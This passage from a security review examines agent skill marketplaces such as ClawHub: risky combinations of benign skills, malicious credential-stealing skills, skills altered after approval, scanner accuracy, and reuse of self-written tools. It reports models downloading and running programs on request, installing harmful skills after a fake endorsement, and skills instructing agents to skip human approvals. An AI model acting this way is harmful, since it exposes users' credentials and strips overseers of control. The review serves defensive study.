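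The researchers therefore audited a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a pattern, 20 for each pattern. They drew the sample from 78,878 matches, which outnumber the 47,075 flagged pairs because a pair can match several patterns. Two language models from different companies judged each match, and a human auditor who could see both verdicts made the final decision. A match was valid if the skills really had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible in some workflow. The auditor upheld 39 of the 200. After weighting each pattern by its share of all matches, an estimated 18.2% of matches are valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

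Estimating the share of pairs that are risky takes another assumption. If flagged pairs are risky as often as matches are valid, then 18.2% of the 22.25% of pairs that were flagged are risky. That is about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600. The estimate rises to 6.78% if every risky pair has exactly one valid match. It could also fall below 4%, because the patterns overlap and the valid matches may cluster in the same pairs. For example, every lethal-trifecta pair also matches data exfiltration and credential theft.

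These figures are uncertain. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of the matches, so two more valid cases among the twenty audited there would raise the overall rate from 18.2% to about 22.5%. The auditor agreed with the two models in all 159 cases where they gave the same verdict, which may mean that the models were right or that their verdicts influenced the auditor. Nobody audited the pairs that the scanner did not flag, so the audit corrects for false alarms but not for dangerous pairs that the scanner missed.

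Still, 4% per pair would be a lot, because an agent with ten skills has 45 pairs. Ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would contain 1.8 risky pairs on average. The gate in this exercise was also stricter than most operators would tolerate. It rejected every skill that both reads files and makes outbound connections, as many useful programs do. An operator who approved some of the 869 rejected skills would often get the same capabilities in a single skill.

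People do not choose skills at random, however. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load together in 20,947 public repositories. It estimates that nearly one in four installed skills sits alongside another that does the same job. Two skills for editing Word documents probably need similar capabilities, so combining them may add less reach than combining two random skills. But people also install skills because they complement each other, which has the opposite effect. The study shows that random pairs are a poor model of real installations, but it measured lost functions rather than security harm, so it does not show whether 4% is too high or too low.

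### Whether a model takes the route

Whether a risky pair of skills leads to harm also depends on whether the model will use them harmfully, which Wang and colleagues tested separately. They chose pairs that together would let an agent download a program from an outside address and run it, showed a model the text of both skills, and asked it directly to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted this in all 39 trials, though it stopped after the download in three. In a more carefully isolated rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku attempted the full sequence every time, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted only the download in eight trials and refused in the ninth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

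Those trials cannot show that the skills made a model comply, because it might have complied without them. The researchers therefore ran a control on six models from other companies. They kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the skills in the model's instructions, with three runs per model.

| Skills installed | Runs in which the model complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 | 94% |
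| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 | 61% |

Models complied most often when they had no skills, and no more often with the risky pair than with an unrelated pair. Each row covers only six models, so the drop from 17 to 11 or 12 may mean little. But the table shows no evidence that the risky pair made models more willing to comply. Whether they complied depended on the request and on the individual model.

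The pair may still be harmful. The models in the control had no tools to call, so the control measured only their willingness to agree and not their reach. The trials with Claude models did not isolate reach either. The code-execution objection applies to them, because those agents had a general command-line tool that could download and run a program without either skill. Measuring what the pair adds would require giving an agent only narrow tools and comparing what it can do with one skill and with both. The control also left out the Claude models, so it does not show how Haiku would have behaved without the skills.

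### Skills that change disposition

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested whether a skill's instructions can make an agent less safe. They gave five models the same harmful requests with and without benign skills, in three benchmarks where agents act in test environments. On average, the skills raised both the share of runs with an unsafe action and accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. In one case, a household agent refused to microwave a phone when it had no skills, but with general guidance from benign skills, it recognised the hazard and still turned the microwave on.

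The skills' relevance to the request seems to explain why this result differs from the control, in which skills lowered compliance if they had any effect. When the skills matched the request, 53.4% of runs contained an unsafe action, compared with 43.4% for skills drawn at random from the same collection and 39.1% for unrelated text of equal length. These models averaged 43.1% with no skills. The risky pairs in the control resembled the random skills, since they included a note-taking program, which offers little guidance on downloading and running software.

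Zhang, Shen and colleagues also removed the step-by-step procedures from the matched skills for one model, Qwen3-30B, and its unsafe rate fell by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark. Clear instructions for uploading a file apparently help an agent make harmful uploads too. The unsafe rate does not show whether the procedures make the agent more willing to do harm or more capable of it, since an agent that understands the procedure may get further before it fails. Neither a gate that lists only a skill's capabilities nor the closure calculation will account for this effect.

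### Whether models join skills unprompted

In SkillReact's trials, the request was for the harmful sequence. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, a skill composition risk (SCR) benchmark that tests whether a model will connect two skills without such a request.

Its first part concerns "capability flow," in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. One skill might list the devices on a network, and a second might change a device's settings. The first can only read, and the second cannot identify a target by itself. Across 150 cases, nine models made five attempts under each condition. An attempt counted as harmful only if the second skill changed the mock environment and the change affected the target the first had found.

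The rate was 0% with the finding skill alone, 1.4% with the acting skill alone, and 33.6% with both under a neutrally worded task. Explicitly telling the models to use both skills raised it only to 35.9%, so most of the combining happened without instruction.

The low isolated rates are less impressive than they look. An attempt with one skill can hardly find a target and also act on it, so the scoring almost guarantees a figure near zero. What the comparison establishes is that the cases really need two skills. The 33.6% is the informative number, and it averages over very different models:

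| Model | Harmful attempts with both skills, neutral task |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |

Every row used the same installed skills. In these cases, an operator who switched an agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have raised the rate elevenfold without submitting any tool for review.

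### When one skill's output becomes permission

The rest of SCR-Bench tests whether the output of one skill can make a model less cautious about the next step. In trust transfer, a skill that presents itself as a security reviewer endorses something, and the model then decides whether to install a harmful skill from a simulated market. Xie and colleagues ran 401 such decisions on each of five models. The models installed the harmful skill 1.1% of the time without an endorsement and 83.9% of the time with one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate with an endorsement, at 25.2%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed the skill every time.

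This is the largest effect in the benchmark, but it is the least informative about combinations of safe tools, because the skill that the agent installs is itself harmful. A gate that examined that skill competently would reject it. The result suggests that agents that choose their own tools may rely on another skill's claims instead of a review. An operator can avoid the problem by having something other than the agent decide which skills to install.

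In tests of authorization confusion, the model must decide on a risky request, in areas such as finance, privacy or staffing, after reading material that contains no actual approval. Across 118 cases and ten models, the approval rate was 15.7% when the material was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% when another skill had given strongly worded advice. The paper's abstract highlights the first increase, which is 72% in relative terms. But the related material was an ordinary description of the task and involved no second skill, so that increase shows that background information sways models, not that skills combine badly. Advice from a second skill added the remaining 7 percentage points.

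A stricter comparison on 52 of the cases supports the same conclusion. It added a condition in which the second skill reported plain findings, with no wording that suggested approval. Models then approved 18.4% of the risky requests, compared with 14.6% with unrelated material, 35.1% with a related task description and 39.6% with strong advice. Passing facts from one skill to another raised approvals by only 3.8 points in this test. The tone of the advice mattered more, but even strong advice added only 4.5 points to the rate with the task description alone.

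### Agents that update themselves

All of these tests began with a harmful request or a scenario designed to go wrong. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that occur without an attacker, in agents that revise themselves from experience. A harness is everything around the model that shapes what it knows and can do. The researchers divided it into memory, prompts and skills, and tools, and used published methods to generate updates to each. The model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same throughout.

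Two bookkeeping changes illustrate the danger. One adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and the other adds a bank account to those the group may use. Neither change gives Bob any money, but together they give him access to the account.

To find such cases, they ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A test was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its task. An eligible test counted as a compositional failure if the run with both updates broke a safety rule. The researchers also inspected the tool calls, and the resulting changes where available, for evidence that the violation depended on the combination of updates.

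| Benchmark | Tests | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They then tested sets of three updates, and counted a failure only if the agent had been safe with no updates, with each update alone and with every pair. Even under this rule, they found 15 failures among 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench. A reviewer who tested every pair would have approved all 18 of these minimal unsafe sets.

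The AgentDojo rate comes from a narrow set of tests. The 600 tests are 60 variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, each run with ten combinations of updates. Each combination pairs the same new tool with either a single memory update or one of nine prompt updates. The 22 failures therefore come from at most ten pairs, and a different tool might have produced none or many more. Agent Security Bench covers 47 tasks for ten simulated agents, in fields from law to aerospace, so its 1.5% rate reflects a wider range of work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say they do not aim to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system.

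Chance may account for part of the lower rate. Suppose an agent broke a rule in 1% of its runs, regardless of its updates. It would usually pass the first three runs, but in 1% of the eligible tests it would then fail the fourth, and the result would look like a compositional failure. Checking the cause of each failure reduces this problem, but repeating every configuration many times would be a stronger safeguard.

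Each of the AgentDojo pairs combines a tool with a change to memory or to a prompt, and a gate for tools never reviews such changes. For an operator with a registration gate, this is more troubling than the rate.

### Unmodified skills and ordinary requests

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, come closest to testing what happens when someone installs two public skills and gives the agent a harmless job. They collected 4,000 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillHub, and named eight harmful behaviours, such as sending out credentials or planting a lasting backdoor. For each behaviour, they picked 70 pairs of skills in three different ways, then gave an agent with each pair an innocent task, such as checking a settings file and listing which required values were missing. They counted a run as harmful only if the harmful consequence occurred in the sandbox,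 whatever the agent said it had done.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Runs that ended in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| To complement each other for that behaviour | 17.0% |
| By relevance to the topic of the behaviour | 7.1% |
| At random | 3.1% |

Complementary pairs caused harm more than five times as often as random pairs, as the theory of combination rules would predict. Their rate of harm ranged from 8.6% for destructive changes to files to 21.4% for sending out credentials. Two skills on the same topic often supply the same precondition, which would explain why topical relevance raised the rate less.

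These comparisons include no runs with one skill or none, so some of the 3.1% may be harm that the agent would have done with its ordinary tools. The difference between 17.0% and 3.1% is better evidence of combination than either figure alone. The results are also reported without the model's name, which is a serious gap because models on SCR-Bench ranged from 0% to 91.5% with identical skills.

The 17.0% figure also doesn't measure a typical user's risk, because Zhou and colleagues started from a harm and searched for skills that would produce it. Users choose skills to do a job, but jobs need complementary skills too. Someone who installs one skill to read the company's accounts and another to email reports has unintentionally chosen a pair much like those in the first row.

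### Why the rates cannot be averaged

For a given request, the chance that an installed set leads to a particular harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{route}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{route}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

The first factor is the chance that the set of tools contains a route to the harm, the second is the chance that the model tries it, and the third is the chance that the attempt works. The studies measured different parts of this product.

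| Measurement | What counts as a case | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, audit | a plausible route | all pairs of skills that passed alone | about 4% |
| Wang and colleagues, isolated trials with Claude models | an attempted call | direct requests, with selected pairs | 0% to 100%, by model |
| Xie and colleagues, capability flow | a completed change in a mock environment | cases built to contain a route | 33.6% |
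| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, pairs of updates | a safety violation during a run | tests in which each update was safe alone | 1.5% to 18.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, benign requests | completed harm in a sandbox | pairs chosen to complement each other | 17.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, benign requests | completed harm in a sandbox | random pairs | 3.1% |

Averaging 4% and 33.6% would not give a meaningful estimate, because the first is the share of pairs that contain a route and the second is the share of attempts that succeed once the experimenters have provided one. The difference between attempted and completed harm is also large. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared individual runs, they found 50 that were safe without skills and unsafe with them. In 24 of those, the agent took an unsafe action but never achieved the harmful goal, so counting only completed harm would have cut the number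 of cases by about half.

Multiplying the rates is no better. Taking 4% of 33.6% suggests that about one random pair in 75 would lead to harm, but this assumes that models follow the routes the auditor judged plausible on ClawHub as often as the different routes that Xie and colleagues built. A model may find some kinds far easier to follow than others. The audit's 4% and the 3.1% for random pairs also measure different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either. The 4% counts routes under ten patterns, whether or not an agent ever uses them, while the 3.1% counts completed instances of one named behaviour at a time.

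Even rates that count the same thing depend on the mix of cases. Pooling the three benchmarks for self-updating agents gives 43 failures in 1,411 eligible tests, or 3.0%, while weighting each benchmark equally gives 11.2%. Neither rate is more correct, because the difference reflects only how many tests the researchers could construct on each benchmark. Deliberate searches can produce even higher figures. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) found at least one harmless-looking agent configuration that led to a harmful action for 75.1% of 473 popular ClawHub skills, but this figure doesn't measure how often users create such configurations.

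To budget for expected harm, an operator would need to measure how often tools combine into harm in a sample of the tool sets people actually install, running ordinary work with the model in use. The operator would also need to repeat those runs with individual tools removed. None of these studies drew such a sample. Their results are more useful for choosing what to examine first. Based on the ClawHub data, that is any tool with an outgoing connection, and based on the other experiments, it is the choice of model.

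## What a registration gate must see and judge

A registration gate can keep an agent from reaching forbidden outcomes only if it meets four conditions. Coverage means that the agent can use only tools that have passed the gate. Accuracy means that the gate rejects unsafe tools. Persistence means that the tool that later runs is the same one the gate approved. Scope means that the review covers the relevant risks, including what the agent could do by combining the new tool with those it already has.

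Together, the conditions are enough to bound reach. Suppose the agent starts with a safe set $T_0$, and the gate accepts a tool $t$ into the current set $T$ only if $\mathrm{cl}(T \cup \{t\})$ contains no forbidden outcome. Each approval then produces a set the gate has just found safe, so the agent is safe after any number of approvals. The argument fails if the agent has tools outside $T$ (coverage), if the check gives wrong answers (accuracy), if a tool in $T$ has changed since its check (persistence), or if the gate checked something other than the closure (scope). The argument also assumes the combination rules are complete and stay correct.

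### A hard case for each condition

A registration gate can miss a tool that another tool brings in from elsewhere. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, an audit of ClawHub, found that most of the malicious skills told the user to install a "prerequisite" from another website, and that program stole passwords. A gate that examined only the skill's folder would miss the program. It would also miss tools that an agent writes for itself and doesn't register.

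Gates have difficulty judging skills accurately because harmful and useful ones can do much the same things. One skill in Koi's audit, rankaj, claimed to be a weather tool but read the agent's settings file, which holds credentials, and sent the contents to an outside address. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a legitimate skill that uses the login token from a user's desktop app to copy meeting notes into local files. Both skills handle credentials and private data, but they differ in whether the data goes where the user expects.

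Remote MCP servers are the hardest case for persistence. An operator can freeze files on its own machines, but a remote server's owner can change the code without changing the tool's name, description or schema. AWS recommends a stricter review and network restrictions for such servers. These measures limit the damage but cannot show that the code is unchanged.

A registration gate can assess a tool correctly and still have too narrow a scope. For example, a skill for releasing software might instruct the agent to publish each version without confirmation. The skill contains no attack, and its author may only want to save time. A review that checks only for malice will approve it, and an operator who relied on that confirmation will lose a safeguard.

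### The steps of a review

ClawHub already has a registration gate. OpenClaw says the registry checks every new version of a skill with its own static analysis, the malware service VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector. An AI agent then weighs the results alongside the publisher's history and labels the version clean, suspicious or malicious before the registry lists it. The process for NVIDIA's own verified skills can also include human review, and ends with a digital signature. According to Koc and colleagues, signing on ClawHub was still only a proposal. Neither description includes a sandbox trial, which a thorough review would add.

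The other steps depend on documentation. NVIDIA's "skill card" records what a skill does, who built it, what it depends on, and its known risks. An attacker can write a false description, so documentation detects little by itself, but it gives reviewers a claim to test. For instance, if a skill described as a weather tool opens the agent's settings file, its behaviour doesn't match its description. Such mismatches are only weak evidence of malice, though. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why scanners had blocked harmless skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. When the stated reason was a mismatch of this kind, the mismatch was real in 43% of cases, usually because the developer had overstated the skill's features or asked for too many permissions.

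Static scanning compares a skill's files with known patterns without running them. VirusTotal contributes the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. A rule that looks for code that reads a settings file and then contacts an outside address would flag rankaj. But rules catch only the patterns someone has written into them. Yang and colleagues tested the rules in two scanners on a set of attacks expressed in ordinary language. The rules in Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills, and those in SkillSpector caught 11.8%.

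A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and assess whether each action serves the skill's purpose. Adding a model raised those two rates to 96.8% and 64.5%. The models' mistakes are often errors of judgement. A reviewing procedure called skill-vetter missed 177 malicious skills across runs with three models, and in 151 of those cases the model had identified the threat and then dismissed it.

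In a sandbox trial, an agent uses the skill in a closed environment while other software records what happens. *Cloak and Detonate* describes one such system in detail.

Version pinning ties the approval to specific files. ClawHub computes a hash for each skill, a short string that changes if any file changes. An operator who compares hashes before every run will detect any edit, but won't learn whether it is harmful. The drawback is that every update needs a new review.

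Human sign-off is for questions that reading the files cannot settle. ClawHub marked a television controller from a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control. One operator might trust the maintainer and accept this, while another might not want the feature. The decision depends on what else the agent can reach.

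### What a sandbox trial adds

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) introduces SkillDetonate, a sandbox that judges a skill by its effects. When the agent opens a sensitive file, the sandbox returns a labelled marker instead of the real secret. Monitoring software follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. The skill fails if the marker reaches an unapproved outside address, or if the skill leads the agent to write outside permitted folders or run a program from an untrusted source.

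SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks on a synthetic benchmark and 87% of attacks from 622 real malicious skills, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless skills. The 622 came from a collection of 703, from which the researchers excluded 81 skills whose effects they could not reproduce in the sandbox. A working gate would receive skills like those too, and if SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate on the full collection would be 77%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from three errors in 150 harmless test cases.

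Most of the precision comes from following the data. Removing the markers and judging skills only by the sensitive actions they took barely changed detection but raised false alarms from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills open a private file or contact a server, but far fewer send the file's contents to that server.

When the trial missed a real malicious skill, it was usually because the agent read the malicious instruction and did not follow it. The trial therefore tests the skill and the model together. A pass with a cautious model is weak evidence that the skill is safe with a more compliant one, so an operator should run the trial with the model that will use the skill. Each trial took about two and a half minutes. Evidence of behaviour is more valuable because attackers can disguise skills to evade scanners, but a trial covers only what happens during that run.

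### How accurate the scanners are

Yang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of scanners, testing six on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows some of their results.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 |
| SkillSpector | rules | 52.0% | 17.3% | 1 |
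| skillscan-security | rules | 85.1% | 50.4% | 25 |
| SkillSpector | rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 20.5 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69.3 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 77.8 |

Catching more malicious skills usually means blocking more harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off on a larger collection. The most sensitive scanner caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 4 harmless ones.

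Skill-vetter has the best overall result in the table, but none of the registries in the study uses it. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, it caught slightly more malicious skills (94.6%) but blocked 30.8% of harmless ones, and it cost about 50 cents per skill instead of a tenth of a cent.

These tests are also easier than an operator's real task. When Yang and colleagues checked the labels of real skills by hand, they excluded skills with unclear intent and well-meant skills that could cause harm. This makes sense in a test of malware detection, but well-meant skills that can cause harm are among the most important cases for an operator with forbidden outcomes. The error rates in the table do not cover them.

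### How far scanners agree

Scanners rarely flag the same skills, so an operator can seldom rely on their agreement for extra confidence in a flag. Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared the three scanners' results on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.082.

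Agreement was also low on another registry, Skills.sh, where *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills.

The scanners can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and unclear instructions. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. For the skills judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

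This makes a simple voting rule unattractive. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would remove 52.8% of the registry, while requiring two flags would remove 9.6%. Requiring flags from all three scanners would remove only 0.69%. It would also block at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them. ClawHub's verdict comes from a language model that receives the scanners' results as input, so these figures describe how the system behaves, not how often it is right.

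*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. An LLM-based scanner caught 61% of the skills they thought needed review, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. They also thought 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged needed review, so a clean result from all three scanners was not a reliable sign that a person would find nothing to question. The sample was drawn from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the registry's records, and "needs review" is a much broader category than "malicious".

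### ClawHub before and after the audit

In February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824.

The audit is better evidence of what happens without a gate than of how gates fail. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills and hiding any skill with more than three separate reports. This relies on people noticing the harm, which they may do only after installing the skill.

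The registry then added VirusTotal scanning, including a language model that reads the whole skill. OpenClaw said that skills judged benign would be approved automatically, suspicious ones would stay available with a warning, and malicious ones would be blocked from download. The registry would also rescan every active skill daily. The new scan improved accuracy but ran alongside publication instead of before it. The later process closed that gap by requiring a verdict before a skill was listed.

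By 31 May, 206 of the 67,453 skills (0.3%) in the data from Koc and colleagues had a malicious verdict, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. This drop does not measure how well the new checks worked, because Koi's researcher validated every finding, while the later figure depends on automated verdicts. A malicious skill that passed the automated checks would count as clean.

ClawHub's gate also covers only ClawHub. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, another catalogue, which indexes more than four million skill files. The gate also doesn't control programs that users download by following a skill's instructions. It can treat any instruction to download a program as a warning sign, but many legitimate skills need to install software. SkillSpector, for instance, flagged the official installation command for a well-known developer tool because someone might compromise the tool's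 download site. Extending coverage to outside downloads therefore tends to produce more false alarms.

### Skills that changed after approval

Attackers on Skills.sh exploited the fact that a skill can change after people install it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports findings from the security company Zenity Labs that the attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless at first. Once people had installed the copies, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and other credentials.

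One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but one user or automated system can install a skill many times, and Zenity could not determine how many people the attack affected. The companies involved removed the skills from the registry, but installed copies stayed on users' machines until the users deleted them.

Pinning would have protected someone who installed an early, harmless version and refused updates, but not a new user who installed the malicious version, unless the gate recognised it. Pinning also cannot detect changes outside the approved files. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR reached about 26,000 agents, by its own count, with a harmless test skill whose linked content could change after the scan. For an approval to remain valid, the gate must therefore either include such content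 in the approved version or prevent the agent from relying on it.

### When the review asks the wrong question

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling an agent to proceed without approval or skip a safety check. They estimate that one in seventeen skills contains such an instruction. In a hand-labelled sample, 70% of these instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in, say, a test environment.

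Scanners often miss passages that reduce oversight because they look for attacks. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners on 400 passages, 61 of which reduced oversight. SkillSpector, using GPT-5.4, caught 46% of those 61, and only 27% of its flags were correct. When the researchers gave the same model their definitions and asked directly about oversight, it caught 61% of those passages, and 71% of its flags were correct. Some scanner rules could not tell a safeguard from its opposite. One SkillSpector rule flagged both "never overwrite silently" and instructions that allowed silent overwriting.

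The study measured what skills contain, not whether agents follow them, so it does not show how many approvals agents skipped. It does show that asking the same model a better question can improve a review.

The review must also cover the agent's other tools, because Wang and colleagues found risky pairs among skills that had passed individually. A public registry cannot check for such pairs because it has no record of what else each user's agent has installed. ClawHub's verdict can make an operator's review more accurate, but the operator must check how the tools combine.

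### Reviewer workload and approval fatigue

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include about 160 malicious ones. The best scanner in their test would catch about 148 of these and wrongly block some 6,300 harmless skills, or more than 40 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a lower rate, with 82 skills containing hidden malicious content among 134,934. At that rate, the same scanner would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each malicious skill caught.

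If a person spent ten minutes on each blocked skill, reviewing the 6,400 or so cases would take about 27 working weeks. A sandbox could shorten that queue. If SkillDetonate tested only the blocked skills, and its errors were independent of the scanner's, about 130 malicious skills and 126 harmless ones would remain, few enough for people to examine. But the two steps together would miss about 19% of the malicious skills, compared with 7% for the scanner alone. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because both tools may wrongly flag an unusual but legitimate skill.

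Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. The conditions for it are present on ClawHub. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues examined, and ClawHub's final verdict marked 37.8% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data as suspicious. Someone who follows every warning loses access to much of the registry, so people have a reason to start ignoring warnings.

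In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report that their company ran SkillSpector's rules on 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings, and read all 276 serious findings. None was malicious, and 269 were false alarms. The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the company had planted as a test. This is one firm's account of its own files, but it shows how reviewers can learn to expect harmless findings even from a useful scanner.

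These figures measure workload, not fatigue, which would require observing whether reviewers become less careful over time. There is some indirect evidence of fatigue. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed security warnings. Sanko and Tian found instructions telling agents to skip approvals, which also suggests that many authors consider approvals a nuisance.

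Growth makes the problem worse. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub almost doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175 skills, and that 41% of listings had more than one version. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time would have had about half as long for each skill, even before counting updates.

Reviewers can choose which skills to examine most closely. The most popular 1% of ClawHub skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of downloads, so reading those carefully is feasible and would protect many users. But an operator should give more weight to what a skill can access than to how popular it is. For example, a little-used skill that can send payments deserves more attention than a popular one that formats text.

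### What an imperfect gate is good for

A gate can be worth having even if it meets none of the four conditions perfectly. Its simplest benefit is removing known bad tools quickly, with little disruption to harmless ones. ClawHub's own rules catch few malicious skills, but they take a twentieth of a second and blocked none of the 591 harmless skills in the test. One good rule could also have removed hundreds of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, because almost all of them used nearly identical tactics.

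A gate also creates a record. ClawHub publishes an audit of each skill, with the scanners' findings and advice for the person installing it. The audit of ClawHub's own registry tool includes a medium-severity warning that the skill may activate too often, and advises users to check any command that deletes or publishes something. Records can also reduce fatigue. Alfred and Bob set their daily scan to report only unreviewed findings, so they would not see the same 269 false alarms every morning.

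Finally, a gate lets the operator withdraw an approval. In the arrangement AWS describes for developers' machines, each client downloads the list of approved servers at startup and typically again every 24 hours. If the operator removes a server from the list, the client shuts it down and prevents anyone from adding it again. By contrast, users of the malicious skills on Skills.sh had to find and delete their copies themselves. Withdrawal cannot recover a stolen password, and it may take a day to reach every machine, but it limits how long a mistaken approval can do harm.

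## Tools that agents write or adopt for themselves

ClawHub can review a skill because a publisher submits it. When an agent writes a tool for itself, nobody submits the tool for review, so no reviewer sees it before the agent uses it unless the operator arranges a review.

### From solution to saved tool

When an agent meets a task that its tools do not cover, it writes and runs code to do the task. If the code works, the agent saves it as a tool with a short description. When a later task resembles that description, the agent retrieves the tool and runs it instead of writing new code.

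Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft using GPT-4, made the practice of agents writing their own tools well known. It wrote small JavaScript programs for jobs such as crafting an item or fighting a zombie, and saved each one after a second call to GPT-4 judged that the job was done. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the agent built complicated skills from simple ones. Voyager checked only whether a program had worked, which is nearly all that matters in a game.

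Alita (2025) applied the loop to a general assistant. When it lacks a tool, it looks for open-source code that might help, writes a script, and wraps the working result as an MCP server. The host then handles it like any other MCP tool, and the format doesn't show whether anyone has read the code.

### Reusing a tool in a riskier setting

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how safely agents reuse tools they have written. They followed Alita's design and built 25 pairs of tasks, each around a known type of software weakness. The first task in a pair is harmless and gives the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive into a folder. The second looks almost the same but is risky. In the archive example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads out of the folder and into the system's own files. A language model judged whether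 the agent handled the second task safely.

The unsafe rate averaged 65.5% across eight models, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model.) On average, the saved tool was itself vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task required. A reviewer who caught every vulnerable tool when the agent saved it would still have missed this second group, nearly half of the failures.

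In one of the paper's additional cases, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of fields such as names and phone numbers. That list may have been adequate for customer records, but the agent later used the tool on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The experiment has no run of the second task without a saved tool. An agent that wrote fresh code to unpack the archive might have made the same mistake, so the 65.5% does not show how much harm reuse adds. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on eleven newer models and reported an unsafe rate of zero before they switched on the loop. But they counted a case as unsafe only if the agent reused a saved tool, so an agent with no saved tools could only score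 zero.

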